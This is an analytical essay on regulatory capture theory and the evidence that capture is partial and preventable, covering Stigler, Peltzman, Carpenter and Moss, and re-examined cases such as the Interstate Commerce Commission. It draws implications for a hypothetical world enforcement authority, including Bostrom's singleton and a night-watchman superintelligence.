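# Evidence that regulatory capture is partial and preventable, and what it implies for a world enforcement authority

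## Capture theory and the case for pessimism about a world enforcer

Regulatory capture is a regulator's shift away from the public interest and toward the interests of the firms it regulates. A regulator here is a public body with legal power over part of the economy. It writes rules, grants and withdraws licences, inspects, fines, and in some industries sets prices. American legislatures at first wrote such controls directly into statutes and city franchises. According to the encyclopedia article *Regulation of Industry*, this method was clumsy, so in the nineteenth century the states began to create standing commissions, starting with the railroads. Congress followed in 1887 with the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). Later federal agencies regulated airline fares, broadcasting, pollution and the safety of consumer products.

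When the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) was five years old, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon be US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek its repeal. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the popular demand for supervision while supervising very little, and to adopt the railroads' views as it aged. *Regulating Business by Independent Commission*, by the political scientist Marver Bernstein (1955), generalized this idea in a chapter called "The Life Cycle of Regulatory Commissions", which describes how an agency begins with a public purpose and the industry gradually comes to dominate it. Olney's letter helped inspire Bernstein, but it is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss 2014) points out that the letter records what one interested observer predicted, not what the commission later did.

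*Theories of Economic Regulation*, by the legal scholar Richard Posner (1974), sketches one mechanism by which an agency might age in this way. A legislature creates an agency when it cares about a problem. Other problems then take its attention, and because bargaining among hundreds of legislators is slow and difficult, it stops watching the agency. But Posner thought the life-cycle story had serious flaws. An industry strong enough to take over an agency ought to have been strong enough to stop its creation. The ICC came to regulate railroads, truckers and barge lines, whose interests conflict, and the story doesn't predict which of them it would serve. Worse, the railroads had supported the 1887 law because it banned the price discrimination that was undermining their cartels, which suggests that the ICC served them from the start.

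### Stigler's argument

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler dropped the assumption that regulation is created to serve the public. He treated it as a product that industries buy and politicians sell.

The state has a power to coerce that no private citizen shares. Stigler listed four things an industry might want from that power: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hurt substitute products or help complementary ones, and price-fixing. Cash is usually not the best of these for the industry, because it attracts new firms that take a share, whereas a barrier to entry keeps the gains among existing firms. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938.

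Such favours cost the public more than they bring the industry, so a democracy ought to refuse them. Stigler argued that it often doesn't because the benefits are concentrated and the costs are diffuse. One of his examples was the quotas that limited oil imports, which he said cost Americans $5 billion or more a year. Spread over roughly 200 million people, that is about $25 each. Hardly anyone will study oil policy to save $25, and the economist Anthony Downs had already called this sensible neglect rational ignorance. The same policy may be worth a fortune to a refiner, so refiners know exactly what is at stake. They are also few enough to organise. The economist Mancur Olson had shown that large groups struggle to do so because each member gains from a successful campaign whether or not he helps to pay for it, so most don't contribute.

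Voters do not vote on oil quotas directly, but every few years choose a representative who stands for many policies, most of which they know little about. If the representative refuses favours to ten large industries, each industry will work to elect someone more obliging, while the far more numerous people whom the favours would have hurt will mostly not notice. Stigler thought that nobody could hold office on the combined support of those who oppose oil quotas, farm subsidies, airport subsidies and unnecessary navy shipyards. Parties need votes and resources, and industries can deliver both, through campaign contributions, fund-raising, jobs for party workers and business for a legislator's law firm. This reasoning supports the paper's best-known thesis, that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and then designed and run mainly for its benefit.

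Stigler's evidence was weaker than his thesis required. By the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks. Railroads lost the most business to trucks on short hauls, so Stigler predicted stricter limits in states where the average rail haul was short. He also predicted looser limits where farmers owned many trucks. He found both patterns. Together with road quality, these two factors accounted for about half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, offer an explanation of the same results that doesn't involve capture. States with long rail hauls may have had fewer people, so heavy trucks would have endangered fewer of them. Stigler's other test, on when states began to license eleven occupations, including barbers and embalmers, gave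 weaker results. More than half of the coefficients were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were not robust.

Stigler was also less absolute than his reputation suggests. The phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in the paper, as Carrigan and Coglianese note. He said that not every large industry gets what it wants, and that politics lets powerful outsiders into an industry's councils. On his last page, he compared complaining that the ICC favours railroads to complaining that a grocery chain sells groceries. To get a different commission, he argued, one would have to change its political support and reward commissioners on some basis unrelated to their services to the carriers. He seems to have meant this as a rebuke to reformers who preach, but taken literally it also describes how to cure capture. Much of the later work on preventing capture is in effect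 about whether anyone can meet those conditions.

### From capture to deregulation

Posner remarked that capture theory had an odd mix of supporters: welfare-state liberals, muckrakers, Marxists and free-market economists. The free-market economists drew the most influential conclusion from it. If agencies serve industry because of how politics works, better commissioners will not help, and the remedy is to remove the power that industry wanted to acquire. Carpenter and Moss call this move from diagnosing capture to dismantling regulation a central stratagem of Stigler's. According to *From Regulation to Deregulation and Back*, the champions of deregulation did little major rethinking of competition or market power, and instead argued that capture was likely and would produce perverse rules.

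The economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, describes in ProMarket (2021), the Stigler Center's magazine, a reform that was first blocked, as the theory predicts, but later passed, which counts against the theory. In 1970 and 1971 Peltzman worked on a White House plan to let railroads and truckers compete. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against it, while the shippers and railroads, who stood to gain, hardly lobbied at all. The plan was dropped after Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House, told the planners that most of the 435 representatives had some truckers and a union branch in their districts. A few years later Ford was president, and he told his economists to make the same reform their highest priority. Within five years of that order, every item on the 1971 agenda was law and the trucking lobby had more or less disintegrated.

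Peltzman argues that the old arrangement had become too expensive. The government had nationalised a bankrupt railroad and was covering billions in losses, and with inflation rising, politicians badly wanted to point to a sector where prices were falling. That is plausible, but it is a large concession, because it means that a concentrated interest with full control of its regulator can lose quickly when circumstances change. Peltzman adds that economists soon replaced the strong form of the theory, in which the industry alone decides, with one in which several interests compete and bargain. He thinks a more modest claim survives, that the industry will always get a hearing and anyone else who wants one has to organise.

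### The world enforcer

All of this concerned truckers, airlines and refiners. Some writers on global risk have considered a single authority able to enforce a few vital rules, such as limits on dangerous AI, against every state and firm. The stakes are higher for such a body, which this report calls a "world enforcer".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) described the most powerful kind of world enforcer in *What is a Singleton?*. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that enforced "certain background conditions", such as security, and otherwise stayed out of sight. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes something close to the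 machine version, an artificial superintelligence that would keep the peace among states much as the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state protects its citizens from violence and theft. A world enforcer need not be as powerful as a singleton. A treaty body with real powers would count as a world enforcer even if its member states kept the means to overthrow it.

A world enforcer is attractive because some problems may be unsolvable while many independent powers sit at the top. Bostrom's first example is an arms race in weapons that could destroy everyone. No state can safely stop alone, but an authority above them all could end the race. The danger is that "all the eggs are in one basket", as he writes. When an ordinary state goes bad, competitors overtake it, neighbours may intervene, some of its people leave, and better-run societies elsewhere give reformers a model. None of these correctives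 would operate under a bad singleton, which might last forever if it had good enough surveillance and control of its subjects.

A world enforcer might also emerge without anyone designing it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the case in which AI progress accelerates so fast that the first project to build artificial general intelligence gains a decisive advantage and becomes a de facto world government. If that project were a private company, its chief executive or largest shareholders would hold power. The regulated firm would own the enforcer from the start and would not need to capture it. Forethought thinks this is the least likely route, since a government would probably take control of the company first. It still counts the possibility as a reason to prefer a project run by several democratic governments under an interim agreement.

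Put Stigler's regulators together with Bostrom's singleton and a pessimistic argument falls out:

1. Regulated interests capture their regulators.
2. A world enforcer would hold the greatest prize any regulator has ever held, so firms and states would try harder to capture it than they have tried with any other.
3. It would have no rival: no competing authority to expose it, outperform it or replace it.
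4. Therefore someone would capture it, perhaps for good.

Premise 3 is true of a singleton by definition but only partly true of a treaty body. Premise 2 looks right but incomplete. Stigler himself observed that costlier favours arouse more opposition, and states whose security is at stake are unlike the ignorant consumers in his model. The argument depends most on Premise 1, which is also the premise that several decades of evidence bear on. That premise is ambiguous, because people who assert it may mean any of three claims.

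One premise of the pessimistic case is that every regulator, or nearly every one, is captured. The pessimist needs this premise to infer from the ICC's capture that a world enforcer, which does not yet exist, would be captured too. If a fair number of agencies escape capture, the pessimist has to explain why a world enforcer would resemble the captured ones, and being a regulator is not enough of a reason. Agencies that imposed heavy costs on a powerful industry over its objections would count against the premise.

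A different claim is that capture is complete, so that once an industry has influence, the agency works only for that industry. How much harm a captured world enforcer would do depends on whether this is true. An enforcer that excused its favourites from some paperwork but still stopped them from building a forbidden weapon would be compromised but well worth having. Even partial capture could matter more here than it does in trucking, though, because an enforcer of vital rules may not have much room for error. Evidence on this claim has to measure how much industry pressure changes an agency's decisions.

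The words "for good" in the conclusion depend on the third claim, that capture is incurable. That claim fails if safeguards measurably reduce industry influence or if captured agencies recover. Weingast (1978) provided an early theoretical case for recovery, with a model in which producers dominate an agency once its issue no longer wins politicians votes from the wider public. In the same model, a captured agency may revive when voters start to care again.

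How common capture is, how severe it is, and whether it can be remedied are separate questions. Capture could affect every agency but be mild in most of them, or it could be rare but permanent where it occurs. Evidence that industry has some influence over every agency does not show that industry prevails in all of them, or that nothing can be done about it.

### The Carpenter and Moss volume

The main challenge to the strong version of the theory began with questions from legislators. In March 2009, after the financial crisis, members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to create an agency to protect consumers of financial products. The Tobin Project, which brought the scholars and lawmakers together, describes what followed in its history, *Preventing Capture*. The Republican staff director of the House Financial Services Committee asked Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard,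 for a memo that came to cover ways of preventing capture at such an agency. A Democratic congressman wrote to ask for help designing an agency that would resist capture. Steven Croley, a law professor at Michigan, sent lawmakers a list of recommendations that included an independent director, an autonomous budget and an advisory board with a consumer-protection mandate.

In 2010, Carpenter, Croley and Moss, who teaches at Harvard Business School, started a project on what limits regulatory capture. The scholars found little research on this question, though there was much on why capture happens. According to the Tobin Project's *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the idea that capture is pervasive and inevitable had become "immutable law" in some circles. The resulting book, which Carpenter and Moss edited and which involved seventeen scholars, came out in October 2013.

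Its introduction argues that scholars and commentators often misdiagnose capture because they accept weak evidence for it, such as the fact that an industry gained from a rule. It adds that deregulation is not a general remedy and may itself be the work of special interests, when firms get rules or enforcement weakened below what the law or the public interest requires. It also argues that capture is preventable, at least at the margins, so researchers should study how captured agencies are instead of sorting them into pure and captured.

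The editors present only the first of these as an established criticism. They call the other two hypotheses, though elsewhere in the same introduction they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" capture can be prevented or mitigated. It is safer to attribute the weaker claim to them. By the Tobin Project's own account, the prospective contributors already believed that capture was often misdiagnosed, so their case studies are not a neutral sample of agencies. Most of the agencies are also American. The misdiagnosis claim also depends heavily on how one defines capture. In ProMarket in 2021, Carpenter complained that critics too often apply the word to any policy that disappoints them, and wondered whether it was time to give it up.

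## Definitions, models and the standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss adopted a much narrower definition of capture than the everyday one. Under their definition, an industry captures regulation when its deliberate efforts repeatedly turn a law, or the way officials apply it, away from the public interest and toward the industry's interests. A single bad decision doesn't qualify, and neither does a long run of bad decisions that the industry did nothing to bring about. The definition applies to legislatures as well as agencies, and the editors write "industry" mainly for convenience, since a trade union or a group of activists could also capture a regulator.

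They argue that anyone who claims to have found capture ought to do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended this move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The first requirement is hard to meet because people define the public interest differently. Some define it as what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, while others use welfare economics to add up the gains and losses to everyone affected. The editors don't choose between these standards, which can conflict. Suppose voters want a food-safety rule that costs far more than it saves, and the food industry persuades the agency to relax it. The industry has captured the agency by the voters' standard but improved policy by the economists'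 standard.

Carpenter later suggested a more practical benchmark in ProMarket, the intent of statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Judges already compare agencies' decisions with statutes, so there is a method for applying it. But it can't detect capture when an industry got its way in the statute itself. Stigler's evidence, on truck weights and occupational licences, mostly concerned laws that state legislatures had passed. Those laws could not count as capture on this benchmark, however large a part the railroads had played.

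### Why benefit is not proof

Stigler proposed a much simpler method in a 1975 note. He advised researchers to work out who gains and who loses from a policy, and to deduce its "truly intended effects" from its actual ones. By this method, if a policy benefits large firms, researchers would conclude that it was intended to.

The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners, and for organisations that represent them, "is virtually certain to succeed". The winners may owe their gains to coincidence, an official's mistake, or a policy that serves the public and also benefits them, rather than to capture. Airlines and passengers, for example, both want crashes to be rare. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter complains that several generations of research have correlated regulators' decisions with industry's wishes, but that few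 of these studies could distinguish capture from ordinary representation or overlapping interests.

One of the editors' examples is a claim by the economist Kip Viscusi about the American limits on cotton dust in workplaces. Once the large firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes to the standard. Viscusi inferred that they had come to like it because the expense kept newcomers out. He may be right, but the rule might also have survived because of inertia, public support, or American institutions that make any policy hard to change. The firms may also have stopped asking because they had already spent the money and repeal would not have given it back.

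Motive does not prove capture either. Nearly every firm has a motive to bend the rules that bind it, so if motive were enough, every regulator would count as captured. The editors think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former airline regulator, comes closest of any American agency to meeting all three requirements. Even there, they say, proof that the airlines' actions caused the policy "remains elusive".

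### Strong and weak capture

Carpenter and Moss call capture strong if it does so much damage that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a new policy and agency. They call it weak if regulation is worse than it should be but still worth having. Moss and Carpenter, in the book's *Conclusion*, put this into a small formula. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the loss to the public from capture. Let η (the Greek letter eta) be the least net benefit that would justify keeping the policy. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if

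B − K ≥ η.

Capture is strong if it reverses that verdict, so that

B − K − C < η.

The dividing line is therefore C = B − K − η. In the four invented cases below, η is zero, so any positive net benefit is enough.

| B | K | C | What the public gets (B − K − C) | Dividing line for C | Capture is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 25 | 35 | 60 | weak |
| 100 | 40 | 70 | −10 | 60 | strong |
| 500 | 40 | 300 | 160 | 460 | pervasive but weak |
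| 45 | 40 | 10 | −5 | 5 | limited but strong |

In the third case the industry has destroyed more than four times as much value as in the second, but the public should keep the regulation because it was so valuable to begin with. In the fourth case the industry has done little harm, but the rule was barely worth having, so even a small loss makes it worse than no rule. Evidence that an industry has a lot of influence is therefore not enough to decide whether to abolish its regulator.

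The classification also depends on the choice of η. If a new agency could deliver a net benefit of 40, it would make sense to set η at 40, and the first case would then count as strong capture, since 35 is less than 40. Whether an agency is worth keeping can therefore depend on whether the country has a better alternative.

Nobody can observe these quantities precisely. C is the hardest to observe because it compares what the agency did with what it would have done without the pressure. C also measures harm, which is an imperfect guide to how far an industry has bent an agency's decisions. A large C, which the editors treat as the mark of pervasive capture, can result from a single corrupt decision. If an agency makes ten thousand honest decisions about dams and one corrupt one, and that dam bursts, its C is enormous even though almost all its decisions were sound. A world enforcer would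 be exposed to this kind of failure, since a single exemption for a forbidden weapon might undo most of the good it had done. C has no upper limit, and an enforcer that used its powers to oppress people could do them more harm than it had ever prevented.

The terms cause some confusion because Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, uses "strong" for cases in which industry effectively writes and carries out the policy, whatever the net effect on the public. The book calls this pervasive capture, which, as the third case shows, need not be strong by the book's definition.

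### Models of partial capture

Partial capture follows almost at once from the later versions of Stigler's theory, in which the losers carry some weight.

In Peltzman's 1976 model, a regulator sets a price to win as much political support as possible. A higher price increases the industry's profits, and so its support, but annoys consumers. As the price approaches the level a monopolist would choose, each further increase adds less to profits. At that level, a small increase adds nothing to profits but still annoys consumers. A regulator who cares at all about consumers' support will therefore set the price below the monopoly level, which gives the industry less than it wants.

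Some invented numbers show how far short. Suppose people buy 100 − p units of a good at price p, and each unit costs 10 to make. Competition would push the price down to 10, and a monopolist would charge 55. Let the regulator count a dollar of benefit to consumers as worth half a dollar of profit to the industry. The regulator then maximises

(p − 10)(100 − p) + ½ × (100 − p)²/2,

where the first term is profit and the second is half of what consumers gain from buying at that price. The best price for the regulator is 40. That is a third of the way from the monopoly price to the competitive one, which sounds like a substantial victory for consumers. But the industry's profit is 1,800, against 2,025 at the monopoly price, so it has kept almost nine-tenths of what it could have hoped for. Partial capture can be quite comfortable for the industry.

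Whether this is weak or strong capture depends on what would happen without the regulator. If the firms would otherwise compete, regulation has raised the price from 10 to 40, and the public would be better off without it. If a single firm would otherwise charge 55, an equally biased regulator has cut the price from 55 to 40 and is worth keeping. Peltzman's model gives a reason to expect limited capture, but no general reason to expect weak capture.

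Gary Becker's 1983 model focuses on pressure groups. Some want subsidies, others have to pay for them, and each can spend effort on influencing the government. Transfers waste resources because people change their behaviour to avoid taxes or collect subsidies. Economists call this waste deadweight cost. Because of it, the payers lose more than the recipients gain, and the gap tends to widen as the transfer grows. For example, an industry's first million dollars might cost consumers $1.1 million, and its tenth million might cost them $3 million. The industry would then be fighting for $1 million while consumers were fighting to keep $3 million. Higher deadweight costs thus discourage the industry and motivate its opponents. By the same logic, a policy that corrects a real market failure has a political advantage, since the winners gain more than the losers lose.

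This picture is more hopeful than Stigler's, but only up to a point. A group's influence also depends on how well it turns effort into pressure, and if consumers are as bad at organising as Stigler thought, a stake three times as large may not protect them. Becker also excluded what the groups spend on fighting each other from his measure of social cost. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that models of interest groups have improved since 1971, but object that the central idea is still that policymakers are for sale.

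### Industry advantage without capture

In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) models how a regulator decides when to approve a new product, using a drug as the main example. Nobody in the model has to buy influence. The regulator wants to protect its reputation for keeping people safe, which approving a dangerous drug would permanently damage, but it also faces pressure from patients who want treatment. In the basic version, it favors no company over another.

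During the review, evidence about the drug's danger comes in gradually, and much of it is noise. Each extra month of review teaches the regulator something, though less than the month before. The regulator's best policy is to approve the drug as soon as

estimated danger < value of approval − value of waiting to learn more.

Early on, the value of waiting is high, so the regulator approves only a drug that looks exceptionally safe. If one company has submitted twenty drugs before and another has submitted none, the regulator already has a fair idea of how careful the first company is. Because the regulator has less to learn by waiting, it approves that company's drug sooner, even if the two drugs are equally dangerous and produce the same trial results. Large companies submit more drugs, so they have this advantage more often. Carpenter proves that they can keep this advantage despite a worse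 than average safety record, provided the record isn't too bad and approval comes early enough.

A second advantage goes to the first company to treat a disease. In the model, patients who already have a treatment stop lobbying for another. Suppose 100,000 people have the disease and the first drug cures 60 per cent of them. A second drug that cures 70 per cent is better, but only 40,000 patients still need it, so it would cure 28,000 people, compared with 60,000 for the first. The regulator is therefore under less pressure to approve the second drug and takes longer to do so. If large companies tend to be the first to treat a disease, they gain this advantage too.

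In this model the industry has done nothing to influence the regulator, but someone following Stigler's method would infer capture, because large, established companies get quicker approvals than their smaller rivals, and a delay that a large company can absorb may ruin a start-up. The model also shows that a regulator free of capture can still produce bad results, since the patients who would have done better on the second drug wait longer for it.

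Carpenter doesn't claim that capture is absent from drug regulation, and the model implies that a company with political influence will gain a larger advantage from entering first. The model also offers a way to distinguish familiarity from capture. If familiarity is the explanation, the apparent effect of a company's size should shrink or disappear once researchers control for how many drugs it has submitted before. The advantage of entering first should also depend on how well patients organise, whereas capture theory predicts that it depends on how well producers organise. Carpenter's evidence in 2004 was suggestive at best. Two studies from the 1990s had found that companies with more submissions got faster reviews, as the model predicts, but those are mostly big companies, so capture theory could also have predicted the result.

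The model's obvious gap is that its companies don't decide strategically which drugs to submit. If strict reviews deterred companies from submitting any bad drugs, the regulator would have nothing left to learn. Carpenter answers that this could not last, because a regulator that trusted every submission would soon start to receive bad ones.

The political scientist Nolan McCarty gets a similar result from the complexity of what agencies regulate. His chapter *Complexity, capacity, and capture* is set in the debates on financial reform after the crisis of 2007, and his later article, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*, sets out a model of this kind. A legislature decides whether to give an agency power over a firm. The firm knows what different policies would do, but the agency can learn about this only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself, so it will rely on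 the firm's knowledge however honest its staff are. Philip Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's volume, explains that firms in McCarty's chapter earn "expertise rents", or profits from knowing more than the agency. The legislature may even do best to choose an agency that sympathises with the firms. Moss and Carpenter add that the result, though it favours industry, can be better for the public than either banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

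Wallach doubts two of the assumptions that drive McCarty's results: that an agency could always obtain accurate knowledge if it spent enough, and that firms fully understand the costs they impose on society. The second is hard to believe of the banks that misjudged even their own risks before 2008. If the industry lacks the knowledge too, the public gains much less from deferring to it. Complexity also doesn't always leave an agency helpless. Moss and Carpenter point to American drug regulation, a complex field in which the information that regulation produces overcomes the problem.

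The right remedy depends on which of these stories is true. Dividing an agency's powers might make it harder for corrupt officials to collude with a firm, but if the problem is a shortage of expertise, it would spread the experts thinner. In Tai's model in *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, industry can shift a regulator's preferences through actions that cost the industry money, and some of those actions also produce useful information. Industry provides this information partly because it hopes to win the regulator over, so a regulator whom nobody could influence might be less well informed.

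### Corrosive and cultural capture

Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for cases where firms get rules or enforcement weakened below what the law or the public interest requires. The term distinguishes these cases from the older kind of capture that Stigler described, in which industries wanted barriers to entry. The agency may inspect too rarely or leave its powers unused. A lenient national regulator may override stricter state laws, as two federal banking regulators did with state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s. Banks can also choose a legal form that puts them under the least rigorous supervisor available. Moss and Carpenter think corrosive capture has become considerably more common than the older kind. Much modern regulation concerns health, safety and the environment, where firms mostly want lower costs.

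The formula has to count the money that lax enforcement saves as well as the harm it does. Suppose a rule has benefits of 100 and costs of 40, and lax enforcement cuts these to 50 and 20. The net benefit falls from 60 to 30, so C is 30 and capture is weak. Corrosive capture can also be strong, because a feeble rule is worse than no rule if it displaces a better one, as the federal mortgage rulings may have done, or if it convinces people that somebody is protecting them, as Olney expected the ICC to do for the railroads' benefit. A world enforcer that looked vigilant and wasn't could be dangerous in the same way, because states that trusted it would have dropped some of their own precautions. For strong corrosive capture, the editors suggest replacing the regulator with a better one instead of deregulating.

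Deregulation is not always capture. The editors are more likely to suspect capture when an agency relaxes the rules on its own than when elected politicians do so with voters' repeated approval.

Cultural capture, a term that the law professor James Kwak develops in the volume, concerns how influence works, whereas corrosive capture concerns what the industry gets. Regulators come to think like the people they regulate, without a bribe or a threat, and may sincerely believe that the policy the industry wants is best for the public. In Wallach's summary of Kwak, officials identify with people in the industry, sometimes because they have worked there or hope to. They defer to high-status executives. They also go easier on people they meet face to face, out of sympathy or a wish to avoid conflict.

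This kind of influence is very hard to diagnose. A bank supervisor who agrees with the banks may have absorbed their outlook through repeated social contact, or may have been persuaded by their arguments. The harm is also difficult to establish. Kwak admits that, however bad financial deregulation looks in hindsight, it is hard to say whether it was clearly against the public interest as people could have understood it at the time.

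Carpenter and Moss count a shift in the climate of opinion as capture only if it harmed the public and came from firms' deliberate efforts to shape opinion for their own benefit. This seems to exclude much of what Kwak has in mind, since an inspector can grow fond of the people he inspects without anyone planning it. Kwak accepts that the phenomenon may not fit the editors' definition, but wants social scientists to study it anyway. That seems right, because an inspector who misses a violation out of friendship puts the public at the same risk whether or not anyone intended the friendship.

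### Is the standard too strict?

Wallach argues that the volume defines capture so strictly that probably no case meets the definition without controversy, and reads the editors' footnote on the Civil Aeronautics Board as an admission of this. Wallach also objects that other chapters use the word much more freely. Susan Webb Yackee infers capture from business groups' heavy participation in rulemaking and their consistent influence over the results. Wallach says her chapter doesn't specify a public interest from which the agency departed or distinguish illegitimate pressure from persuasion. Luigi Zingales extends the idea to academic economists, who may want seats on corporate boards or data that only companies can supply. Under this extension, as Wallach reads it, an economist can count as captured merely for taking political constraints into account when giving advice.

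Wallach thinks this looseness has a political purpose. The old theory helped to justify deregulation, and the new one would help to justify more regulation. In both cases, people can impugn their opponents' motives by alleging capture, without having to show that the policy is bad. He finds Kwak's chapter especially one-sided because Kwak considers arguments for strict financial rules on their merits but treats support for looser rules as a symptom of capture.

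The inconsistency is real, so findings of business influence under Yackee's looser test can't be counted together with findings of capture under the editors' definition. But this is a fault in how some contributors apply the concept, not in the definition itself. The suspicion about political purposes is weaker. A scholar's wish for more regulation doesn't prove bad scholarship, just as an industry's wish for less regulation doesn't prove capture.

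Posner goes further, and his chapter in the volume suggests retiring the term "in the interest of clarity". Four decades earlier, in 1974, he had called the economists' version of capture theory the most promising one, despite significant weaknesses in its logic and evidence. The early theorists were writing about commissions that each governed one industry and often ran it rather like a cartel, so it made sense to speak of the industry taking over the commission to use it against competitors. An environmental agency regulates hundreds of industries, which want it to leave them alone. Moss and Carpenter agree with Posner about how regulation has changed, but keep the term because they define it more broadly. The dispute is largely about a word, but it is a useful warning, because using one word for different kinds of agency makes it easy to forget that evidence about the old airline and trucking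 commissions may not apply to the others.

The more serious problem arises when someone applies the strict standard and finds nothing. Carpenter and Moss concede that they may under-diagnose capture by requiring proof of intent, but they accept the risk because they believe over-diagnosis is far more common. That policy is sensible for a scholar who is about to recommend abolishing an agency. But in their conclusion they write that credible evidence of strong or pervasive capture is difficult to find, and that they suspect both are quite rare. The lack of evidence gives only limited support to that suspicion, because if hardly any case could meet the standard, few would meet it even if such capture were common.

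The editors think that explicit purchase of regulators is the exception in the United States, and that implicit deals are almost certainly more typical. If they are right, the most common forms of influence are also the hardest to prove, because they leave few traces. An official who hopes for a job in the industry can act on that hope without ever mentioning it. A threat of political or legal retaliation can work so well that the industry never has to carry it out, leaving no retaliation for a historian to discover. Under cultural capture, there may be no deal at all.

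Finding no proof of capture is more reassuring when a captured agency would probably have left some. Suppose an investigator starts by putting the probability that an industry has captured an agency at 50 per cent. If captured agencies leave discoverable proof 80 per cent of the time, and honest ones never do, finding nothing should lower that probability to about 17 per cent. If captured agencies leave proof only 20 per cent of the time, it should fall only to about 44 per cent. A failed search is more informative when investigators have archives, sworn testimony and internal emails. If nobody has investigated an agency, the lack of proof is no reason to lower the estimate.

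None of this justifies assuming hidden influence wherever no open influence is found. That assumption would make the theory impossible to refute, which was the problem with Stigler's method. Companies also often file comments, testify and lobby publicly under their own names, so it may be fairly easy to show what they wanted and what they did to get it. It is harder to show that the regulator would have decided differently without those efforts.

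In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (2012), written for a symposium on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, legal scholar Sidney Shapiro proposes a lower standard of proof. Shapiro grants that an agency can adopt a policy industry favours without ignoring the public interest, but would presume capture when an agency consistently adopts the health, safety and environmental policies that regulated firms propose. This presumption would be an unreliable way to count captured agencies, because the honest but dependent regulators in McCarty's model might well be presumed captured too. It works much better as a reason to open an investigation, since a false alarm at that stage takes up some officials' time, while a missed case may do far more harm.

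By the same reasoning, the designers of a new regulator don't need to prove that an industry captured its predecessors before adding safeguards, just as a bank doesn't need evidence of theft before checking its cashiers' tills. But the claim that most regulators resist capture is empirical and needs positive evidence of its own. The best evidence would come from cases where the industry's wishes and the public interest clearly diverged, and where someone has checked what the agency did and why. Carpenter complains in ProMarket that there are still no agreed measures or warning signs for capture. He thinks that inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American government, have the investigatory powers to trace industry influence, but worries that they are too busy to do so.

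## Famous capture cases re-examined

Much of capture theory's appeal comes from stories that people repeat without checking. *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, edited by Carpenter and Moss, re-examines four of them: the early Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), a 1927 decision about radio frequencies, the policing of coal mines, and the agency that supervised offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon spill. It concludes in each case that earlier writers were too quick to find capture. That conclusion is clearly right about the radio decision, but the other three cases are harder to judge.

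### The Interstate Commerce Commission

The popular case against the ICC rests largely on one letter and one book. Richard Olney wrote the letter on 28 December 1892, and according to Carpenter and Moss, critics have cited it frequently ever since, even on the floor of the US Senate. In 1973 an essay in The New York Review of Books called it a "telling document" about the origins of regulation, but misdated it to 1894 and described Olney as the newly appointed attorney general. Olney was still a corporate lawyer when he wrote it, so the mistake made a private lawyer's advice to a railroad president look like an admission by a cabinet member.

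The same essay includes a passage that Carpenter and Moss leave out. In it, Olney warned that an attempt to abolish the commission would probably fail, and that if the railroads argued it was useless, the likely result would be to give it the power it lacked. He also tied its usefulness to the limits the courts had placed on its functions. So in 1892 Olney described the commission as weak and only predicted that it would become friendly to the railroads.

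Gabriel Kolko's *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) made a bolder claim than Olney's. According to Harbeson's summary in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916* (1967), Kolko held that the railroads were "the most important single advocates of federal regulation", ahead of the farmers and merchants who paid the freight. In his account, the railroads could not keep rates and profits stable by themselves and hoped the federal government would do it for them. They also expected a federal regulator to be less punitive than the states and easier to influence. Kolko conceded that the railroads had not started the movement for regulation, and that Congress could not have passed the law without support from shippers. But he thought the shippers were so divided that the railroads could always recruit enough of them.

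Kolko's use of his sources has not stood up well. Bradley and Donway, in *Gabriel Kolko's "Political Capitalism"*, checked some of his quotations against the originals. In one, Kolko quoted Albert Fink, who ran the railroads' voluntary agreements to share traffic, as telling a House committee in 1882 that "the first step" should be to legalise these agreements. Kolko's ellipsis left out the words "to that end", which referred to what the government ought to do if voluntary efforts failed and it had to act. On the next page of his testimony, Fink said it would be much better for the government not to interfere yet, and perhaps not ever.

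Bradley and Donway also think that Kolko mistook concessions for requests. In 1885 Charles Francis Adams Jr., the president of the Union Pacific, asked a Senate committee for a commission that could only investigate and publish its findings. He accepted a stronger one after the senators made clear that they would not consider so weak a body. This is a serious objection to much of the historical work on capture, because an industry that fears a harsh law has good reason to praise a mild one, and a historian who finds that praise in an archive can easily mistake it for enthusiasm. Bradley and Donway are free-market writers, and free-market writers had been praising Kolko for fifty years, so they had little ideological reason to criticize him.

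Kolko may still have been partly right about who gained. Prager (1989), in *Using Stock Price Data to Measure the Effects of Regulation*, found that the 1887 act raised railroad share prices and that court decisions in the 1890s severely restricting the commission's powers lowered them. Investors seem to have preferred a stronger commission, which supports Kolko but is hard to reconcile with Olney's view that the commission was useful to the railroads with its powers limited.

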